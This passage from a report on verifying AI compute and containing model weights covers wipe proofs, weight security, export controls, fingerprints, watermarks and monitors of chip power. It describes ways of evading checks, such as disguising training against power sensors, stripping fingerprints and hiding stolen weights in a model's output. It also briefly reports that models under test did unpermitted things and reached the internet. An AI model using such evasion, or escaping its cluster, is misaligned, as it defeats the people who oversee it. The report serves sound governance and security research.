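2. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each dependent on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The inspector asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer.
4. A machine that had kept a checkpoint in some of that space would have to recalculate the missing values, and would be too slow.

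Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* assumes a time limit of one millisecond, in which the processor it tested could calculate about 40,900 hashes. It therefore uses only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. To get enough of these, the machine has to calculate far more values than it keeps. Filling 130 GiB of memory in one piece would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made this much faster, and Amodo Design estimates that filling a compute tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

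Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo Design filled a 1 TB solid-state drive in about an hour and 35 minutes, averaging only 160 MiB per second despite an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. At that average speed, filling the 15 TB of disk space in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

Amodo Design reports no trial of wiping a whole rack, though some readers have concluded that it wiped one in 24 hours and left more than 100 TB unwiped. The 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives at once might shorten it. The 100 TB figure appears to be someone else's extrapolation from the spare flash memory inside solid-state drives, which a computer can't normally address. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB to remain unwiped, but it links that figure to a minimal operating system, so the figure may not include the spare flash.

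One GiB could hold about 0.1% of Llama 3.1 405B's 16-bit weights, while 100 TB could hold more than 120 complete copies. To use the spare flash, a cheating developer would probably have to rewrite the software that controls its drives, which is difficult but within a government's ability.

The method is better suited to the memory of AI chips than to a storage system. The machine has to fill all its memory at once, because otherwise the developer could move a checkpoint from one part to another during the test. Meta's storage for Llama 3 had 7,500 servers with about 32 TB each. At the speed of Amodo Design's drive, filling one server's drives one at a time would take about two days, and all 7,500 servers would have to be out of use at the same time. Meta would also need somewhere else to put the 240 PB of data it wanted to keep, and the inspector would have to make sure that the deleted checkpoint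 wasn't stored there.

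## Why are model weights and their copies hard to limit?

Deleting a model's weights from one machine does not affect copies elsewhere, and making another copy is easy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 1 TB, which fits on one consumer hard drive. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centres, can transfer them in 80 seconds.

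Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it, because the chips have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB, so a 1,000 GB file of weights needs a server with eight of them, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is working on. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $210,000 a year. An inspector is unlikely to be able to count the files, but the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

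### How many copies can a cluster run?

The maximum number of copies a cluster can run at once is its number of chips divided by the number each copy needs. The table shows this maximum for 16,384 H200s and the trillion-parameter model.

| Number format | File size | Chips per copy | Most copies at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2 TB | 16 | 1,024 |
| 8-bit | 1 TB | 8 | 2,048 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 4 | 4,096 |

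The owner can run more copies by compressing the weights, usually with some loss of quality, or by using a smaller model. A model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits fits on one chip, so the same cluster could run 16,384 copies.

One copy can hold many conversations at once, so the amount of text generated is a better measure of use than the number of copies. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters and needs 10^11 FLOP per token. Eight H200s peak at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP8. At 10% utilisation, they would generate about 16,000 tokens per second, and the whole cluster would generate about 32 million. An inspector can make this estimate from the number of chips and the rough size of the model, without finding any of its files.

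The hardware limit restricts large-scale use of a model, but it does little to stop someone from possessing the weights. A single eight-chip server could still generate 1.4 billion tokens a day, and it is far too small for a regulator to notice or for a reporting rule like the one in the revoked US executive order to cover.

### Leaked and published weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to shut down. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned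 it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600.

The leak apparently didn't require a break-in, because Meta had already sent the files to many people. Meta published later Llama models itself. A developer that publishes weights can stop hosting them or sue someone who breaks the licence, but it can't recall the copies. Casper and colleagues say open resources provide a "zero-effort capability floor", since anyone can start from them. New releases can raise that floor, which stays in place even if a developer withdraws a model.

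Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, but the gap varies between tests. In June, Zvi's *AI #173* reported that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model at solving puzzles from the game Opus Magnum. It did worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but better than Claude Opus 4.8, then one of the leading closed models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of major Chinese ones.

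If these estimates are right and Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, protecting a closed model delays the spread of similar capabilities by perhaps a year or less. Even that delay can be very valuable because defenders can use the time to fix software and prepare, but a theft would end it immediately.

Open weights also have benefits. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that they let people with fewer resources take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few developers, and let users run models without sharing their data. In 2024 it advised against restricting open weights for now, and recommended that the government monitor their risks, including the difference in capabilities between open and closed models.

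### How developers protect weights

RAND, an American research institute, published the most widely used scale of weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each of the scale's five levels describes the attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
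| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its main recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

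A company with many customers will find it difficult to keep the number of copies of its model weights small, because every server that answers requests has the weights in memory. If a cluster runs 2,048 copies, the company has to protect each one. Anthropic's security also depends partly on the security of the cloud companies that sell access to Claude.

Confidential computing reduces this problem. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the network, and the chips decrypt them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. A separate system releases the key only after checking a signed report from the hardware to confirm that the server is running approved software. This protects the weights from a dishonest employee at a cloud company, as long as the chips and the approved software have no serious flaws.

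Developers can also limit the rate of outgoing data, so that a large file takes longer to steal. Sending out the 1 TB file takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second but 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. A limit of 1 megabit per second on each server wouldn't slow responses to users, because the eight-chip server sends them only about 0.5 megabits of text per second, at 4 bytes per token.

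A limit on the whole cluster's outgoing data is much less useful. All 2,048 servers together send about 1 gigabit of text per second, which adds up to the size of the model about every two hours. The developer therefore needs limits on individual servers and some way to check that the outgoing data is the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trusted system should recompute a sample of answers and flag any that the model was unlikely to have produced. They estimated that this could slow a theft of weights hidden in the answers by a factor of more than 200.

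When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a combination of such measures, including more than 100 security controls. The controls included two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of the only programs staff computers could run, and early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic didn't claim that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, so its target was roughly SL3.

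In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, partly to protect the weights better. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay for this purpose in its October share-sale prospectus. Improving security before pretraining makes sense because the run produces valuable checkpoints long before it ends, and tightening it later can't undo a theft.

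Anthropic now requires tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

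Tightly limiting a cluster's outside connections also makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere. Since July, several developers have reported that models under test did things nobody had planned or permitted, and some of those models reached the internet.

### A US export control on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, including fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that BIS would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a list of close allies. BIS believed no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

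The US AI Diffusion Rule tried to deal with how easily weights can be copied. It covered weights produced in other countries if the developer had trained them on controlled American chips. A company from an allied country could keep weights in most other countries without a licence, but only in a facility that met security standards. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text, also warns cloud companies that if they help a customer from outside the allied group train a controlled model, there is a substantial risk that the weights will cross a border "due to their digital nature".

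The control didn't apply to:

- published weights;
- a closed model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher;
- a closed model trained with less compute than the largest model with published weights.

The last exemption would have raised the threshold as developers openly released models trained with more compute, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could have freely exported closed models trained with fewer operations.

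BIS exempted open models because US export rules generally don't cover published information, and because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve very little. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now.

But the exemption allowed a developer that needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer to avoid the requirement by publishing them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the exemption could encourage countries outside the allied group to turn to open-source development as an "escape hatch".

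The AI Diffusion Rule never had any practical effect on weights. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement removes the control on weights and focuses on chips and remote access to them.

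### What the June 2026 order restricted

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

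The US government was worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes the evidence and says the demonstration found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the order restricted access to a running model. A foreign employee could have breached it by asking Fable 5 a question, even if the weights never left the server. The order did not limit training compute or the number of copies. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

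The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators didn't think it already had that power. The order also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied to foreign persons from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

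On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Anthropic could comply within hours because customers used the models through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the models even after Anthropic shut down its own service.

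The White House faced the same difficulty in August, when it previewed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests this is partly because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, which makes a safety review less useful. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. A review before release would at least happen while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

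### Fingerprints and watermarks

Once a copy has spread, an investigator may still be able to find out where it came from, using fingerprints to identify the model or watermarks to identify its output. But investigators can't use either to count the copies, because they can't test a copy on a computer they don't know about.

The simplest way to fingerprint a model is to use its weights. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2023) calculates quantities from the weights that change little during fine-tuning and stay the same if someone reorders the units in a layer. The investigator needs the weights of both models, so this works for published models and seized files but not for a model that people can only use through a company's website.

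A resemblance between two models can also be hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's open Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models and alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen, which Huawei denied. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need to know how often unrelated models score that high, or see Huawei's training records.

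A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model by training it to give an unusual, fixed answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can test a suspect model without seeing its weights. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 language models, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse. With that many, a developer could give each customer's copy a different set and trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

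In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy. Knowing the source may have helped Mistral deal with that customer, but the company couldn't take back the file.

Planted fingerprints are less reliable against someone who is trying to remove them. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting methods against deliberate evasion and defeated most of them. A match is still good evidence of copying, but failing to find one shows very little. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is a further problem because the new model's weights may not resemble the original's at all.

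Watermarks for text rely on statistics. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a scheme in which software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, then slightly raises the probability of green tokens. If the parts are equal, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would have 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in about one in 100 million unmarked passages.

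When software adds a watermark to a model's text as the model runs, someone with a stolen copy of the model can leave the watermark out. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce watermarked text without the extra software, but further training on ordinary text removed the watermark.

Text watermarks may be more useful against distillation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark, detectable in favourable conditions even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. To use this against a competitor, a developer would have to watermark its model's answers before the competitor collected them.

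## How can outsiders check a developer's figures?

Fingerprints and watermarks can help to show where a model came from, but not how much compute its developer used. Regulators mostly rely on the developer to calculate that amount. To check the calculation, an outsider has to confirm both that each declared training run was as described and that the developer carried out no other large run. The second check is separate because an inspector could verify every figure in a report without learning about a cluster that the report leaves out.

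*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each of these tasks in two. This RAND working paper has not had formal peer review and covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Task | Question for the inspector | Main methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking records | Did the declared run really produce this model? | Recomputing parts of the run; signed logs from the chips |
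| Evaluations | Do the declared model, data and code follow the rules? | Tests on computers that both sides trust |
| Compute accounting at declared sites | Has a known data centre left out any large jobs? | Chip-hours, power and network measurements |
| Detecting undeclared sites | Are there clusters that nobody has declared? | Chip registries, site inspections, satellite images, informants |

A developer trying to hide a training run would choose the method the inspector is least likely to detect. If the inspector had a 95% chance of spotting a false record but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site, a determined violator would use an undeclared site, and the chance of catching it would be about 20%.

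Evaluations matter most for rules about a model's abilities or data, and they have little bearing on compute totals.

### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a protocol for checking training runs without giving the inspector the developer's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works as follows:

1. A directory records who owns each data-centre AI chip, starting from the factory.
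2. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. At this stage it gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript.
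4. The inspector chooses chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to those weights. It does so on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The inspector recomputes randomly chosen segments of the run there and confirms that each one ends close to the next checkpoint.
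6. Programs on the same cluster then check whether the run followed the rules, for example by adding up its compute. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

Inspecting one chip can be enough to reveal a training run. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each chip holds a piece containing millions of numbers or more, which keep changing during training. A different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same piece.

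### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

How outsiders can check a developer's figures depends on how much of the developer's chip stock a run would occupy. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads an undeclared run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year.

- At full speed, the run needs only 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part.
- Each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so it has a 95% chance of having saved at least one in the past 30 days.
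- Multiplying the two gives each inspection about a 0.30% chance of finding evidence.
- After 771 inspections, the chance of having found nothing is 0.997^771, or about 10%.

The inspector therefore needs 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
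| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

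The same formula gives a manageable number of inspections for a single large developer today. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If they were all H100s, catching a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,330 inspections a year, which one or two people could do. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 13,300 a year.

Shavit's assumption that chips run at full speed is cautious, because a run at 40% utilisation would need 2.5 times as many chips and be easier to find. But the 90% figure applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run passed the threshold, since the developer could have stopped before then. The regulator would need more inspections to catch runs soon after they pass it.

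### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol's assumptions are a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. It works only if the chips log accurately, inspectors can detect tampering, and the directory is complete. It also depends on frontier training continuing to need large numbers of data-centre chips, which is less certain now that developers can improve models with less pretraining. Even if all these assumptions hold, the protocol can't show where copies of the finished weights have gone.

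The inspector must also be able to tell a genuine transcript from an invented one. Shavit calls this problem "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it unsolved. Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data partly solves it, but doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

Scientists also use AI chips for climate models and other simulations, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the protocol would provide no information about them.

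In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and put it one to five years away. Some of the parts already exist, including chips with confidential computing, which NVIDIA and other companies sell. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit. A limited, open-source program can also issue signed certificates linking a model to the code and data that produced it.

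Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for a treaty between rival states. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. Firmware updates can't repair every flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes progress on such proofs for training. It explains that training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the updates to the weights, the optimiser's state and the random sampling of data. In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs for frontier training runs because they needed too much extra computation.

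### What a cloud company can see

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already keep detailed records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these records to check developers' reports.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Who is renting |
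| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | The likely type of work |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of compute |
| Job | Code, data, training settings | No | Which model the customer trained, and on what |

An estimate of a developer's compute starts with the cloud provider's billing records. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours of use to get the most compute the customer could have used. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days can get at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16, too little to train a model past the American threshold of 10^26. In FP8 the maximum is 1.5 × 10^26, so the provider needs to assume the fastest format the customer might have used.

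The provider can then replace the maximum with an estimate of actual use, either by assuming a typical utilisation or by measuring activity through chip counters, memory traffic and power. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The chip count looks too high, since the hardware formula gives about 38,000 at the BF16 peak. A regulator would need to specify which peak speed and utilisation to use, or two providers could report different totals for the same job.

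Finally, the provider identifies what kind of job used the compute. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten types of AI model, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Researchers mostly ran the jobs in such datasets themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

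Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs and ten were reportable training runs, wrongly flagging 5% of the others would produce about 50 false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare their large jobs and investigating only the doubtful cases.

A provider's records of a customer's chip use are relatively cheap to compile, and they reveal neither code nor data. Because they omit both, they can't show which model the customer trained, whether several jobs belonged to one model or whether the customer used synthetic data. They also cover only that provider's chips, so a regulator would have to combine three sets of records for a developer that rents from three companies.

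### When the developer owns the data centre

The check loses most of its value when the developer is its own provider. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, so there is no outside provider's bill to compare with the 30.84 million chip-hours in its model card. Google is in a similar position. Heim and colleagues propose giving a company's internal computing division the same duties as a commercial provider, so that the company couldn't avoid the rules by renting to itself. But the records would then come from the company the regulator is trying to check.

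Renting compute doesn't guarantee independent records either. OpenAI has had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, so these providers have a commercial interest in the developers' success. A provider that falsified its invoices would still take a serious legal risk. A regulator that can't rely on a provider's records needs measurements from its own equipment.

### Measuring chips from outside

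Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use measurements for compute accounting:

- Count the hours for which the chips are active, and assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. The developer has to explain any hours left over.
- Estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, and compare it with the declared total.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce.

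Llama 3.1 405B suggests how precise the first method might be. At 43% utilisation, the highest Meta reported, the detailed operation count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for 26.5 million of the 30.84 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million, or 14%, probably went on stoppages, slower stages and later training. But at 40% utilisation, those hours would also be enough for a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. This kind of accounting can therefore rule out a second run as large as Llama's, but not a much smaller one.

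Power use is also hard to convert into an amount of compute, because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the memory traffic, the temperature and the clock speed. Researchers have therefore concentrated on using the pattern of power use to tell training from inference. The weight updates in training leave a distinctive mark in the current, and inference has no such updates.

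For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, with an idle chip counted as one. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

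They then disguised training in four ways and made 680 recordings of it. Without any earlier examples of a given disguise, the software still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth in 48% to 88% of recordings, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Gargiulo and Kulp report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached similar accuracy with the chip's built-in sensors, but detected the hardest disguise they tried in only 43% of cases. Built-in sensors cost almost nothing to read, but the operator controls the software that reads them, so an inspector can't be sure the readings are genuine.

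In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software to recognize the current an H200 GPU draws during declared work and to raise an alarm when the current looked different. The software needed no examples of forbidden work. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

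At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour. An inspector could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large run involves thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip. His model had 168 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many.

The result also depends on a trustworthy recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and the inspector notices the mistake. A corrupt recording can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures, but not all.

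Putting a sensor on every chip could require millions of devices, as well as regular site access for inspectors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a single power measurement for the whole facility. In its mathematical model, the repeated steps of a training run add a regular rhythm to the power use, while inference does not. The site's own electrical equipment can suppress that rhythm before it reaches the meter, so its absence wouldn't prove that nobody was training.

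An inspector could also monitor the data cables with the hashing devices proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. These devices are only a schematic design so far, and they can't detect a cluster that has none installed.

### Registries and undeclared sites

To find undeclared clusters, an inspector needs to know how many chips exist and who has them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size needed for efficient training. An international body could record each chip at the factory and update the entry whenever somebody sold or scrapped it. The last registered owner would have to explain any missing chips.

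Baker and colleagues would check a registry by inspecting random samples of chips, perhaps with cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The registry would reveal how much computing power a company or country has and where that power is located. They consider this information less sensitive than models or code, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

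The main gap in a new chip registry would be the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors could trace many of them through sales records and site visits, but they could not prove that they had found them all.

A stricter version would use chips or servers that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a licence, so an undeclared cluster would soon become useless. The scheme would require hardware that its owner can't alter, which is a major unsolved problem, and it would give whoever issued the licences the power to disable other people's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

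### Simpler checks

A regulator can look for inconsistencies without new hardware by calculating a run's compute from both the chip-time and the model's design, as described earlier. This works best when a cloud company supplies the chip-time, because otherwise both sets of inputs come from the developer. Even when the developer is honest, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so comparing them can expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of five, but not one that is wrong by 20%.

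Another warning sign is a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. Baker and colleagues propose a related test within a single training run. The performance of successive checkpoints should follow a smooth scaling curve, and a departure from it could indicate a false record. Neither test proves that a developer has lied. An honest developer with a more efficient method, such as reasoning training, could look like one that had under-reported its compute. Distillation can have a similar effect.

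Auditors can use a developer's spending to estimate its compute. At $3 per chip-hour, $300 million buys 100 million H100-hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer declared a single run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor could ask how it used the rest. The rest may well have gone to experiments, since final runs have accounted for only about a tenth of some developers' R&D compute spending. The auditor therefore needs a breakdown by job as well as the invoice. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether a company's explanation makes commercial sense. An AI developer that claimed to have spent $1 billion on compute for weather simulations would deserve further questions.

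Illinois's annual audits could include such checks. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for long periods, could go further. With access to the system that assigns jobs to chips, they could compare the logs with the declared totals every week and follow up on anything odd. They couldn't check a cluster that the company hadn't shown them, and they would learn a lot about the company's methods. Baker and colleagues discuss using AI agents as auditors because the agents' memory can be erased afterwards, but say it is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough.

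Whistleblowers can help with all four tasks, including the search for undeclared sites. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers, who receive 10% to 30% of the fines they help to secure.

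Baker and colleagues would also let employees confidentially check some of their employer's declarations against what they know, and meet inspectors regularly in person. But employees' silence doesn't show that a company is complying, because a small, loyal team might keep a secret, and fewer people may know about each run as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Cost, maturity and trade secrets

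The ratings in this table are approximate, because few of the technical methods have had a trial in a working data centre.

| Method | Cost | Maturity | What the checker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing segments | Moderate: stored checkpoints, a trusted cluster and some repeated training | Small experiments | Only the verdict, if the trusted cluster is secure |
| On-chip logging | Low per snapshot, but very high if chips need replacing | Design, with some existing parts | Hashes and chip identities |
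| Cryptographic proofs | Very high for large runs | Research | Almost nothing beyond the result |
| Cloud accounts | Low | Mostly uses existing records | Number of chips, timing and type of work |
| Power sensors | High if every chip needs one | Laboratory tests on single chips | Type and timing of work, and possibly details of the model |
| Network gateways | High, with new equipment at each site | Schematic design | Hashes, and the volume and timing of traffic |
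| Chip registry | Moderate, but needs many countries | Builds on existing supply-chain tracking | Number, owner and location of chips |
| Comparing estimates and performance | Low | Usable now | Chip-hours, model size, amount of data and test scores |
| Audits | Moderate, mainly staff time | Routine in finance, new for compute | Invoices and job records |
| Embedded evaluators | High per company, because the work is continuous | Depends on the access the company grants | Potentially most of the company's methods |
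| Whistleblower programmes | Low | Well established in other industries | Little, if the rules limit what employees may disclose |

Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. An inspector's recordings from power sensors could therefore be valuable to a competitor, and would themselves need protection.

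A national regulator can rely heavily on the cheaper methods because it can demand documents, question staff and punish a company for false records. Rival governments have much less reason to trust each other's invoices or auditors. Baker and colleagues expect that states could build several independent layers of checks, but warn that states will probably still be able to get around the technical ones until hardware security and the detection of false records improve substantially. Until then, an agreement between rivals would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, whose reliability is hard to estimate.

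## What caps have been proposed, and how would they work?

Compute caps need better measurements than thresholds do. A developer that under-reports its compute may escape an evaluation or an audit under a threshold, but under a cap it could train a model that the law forbids. Several recent proposals would limit something other than total training compute.

| What it limits | Proposal | Who would enforce it | What happens at the limit |
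| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations in training | Aguirre's training cap | Governments, partly through the chips | Training has to stop |
| Speed of operation | Aguirre's operating cap | Governments, partly through the chips | The system can't run any faster |
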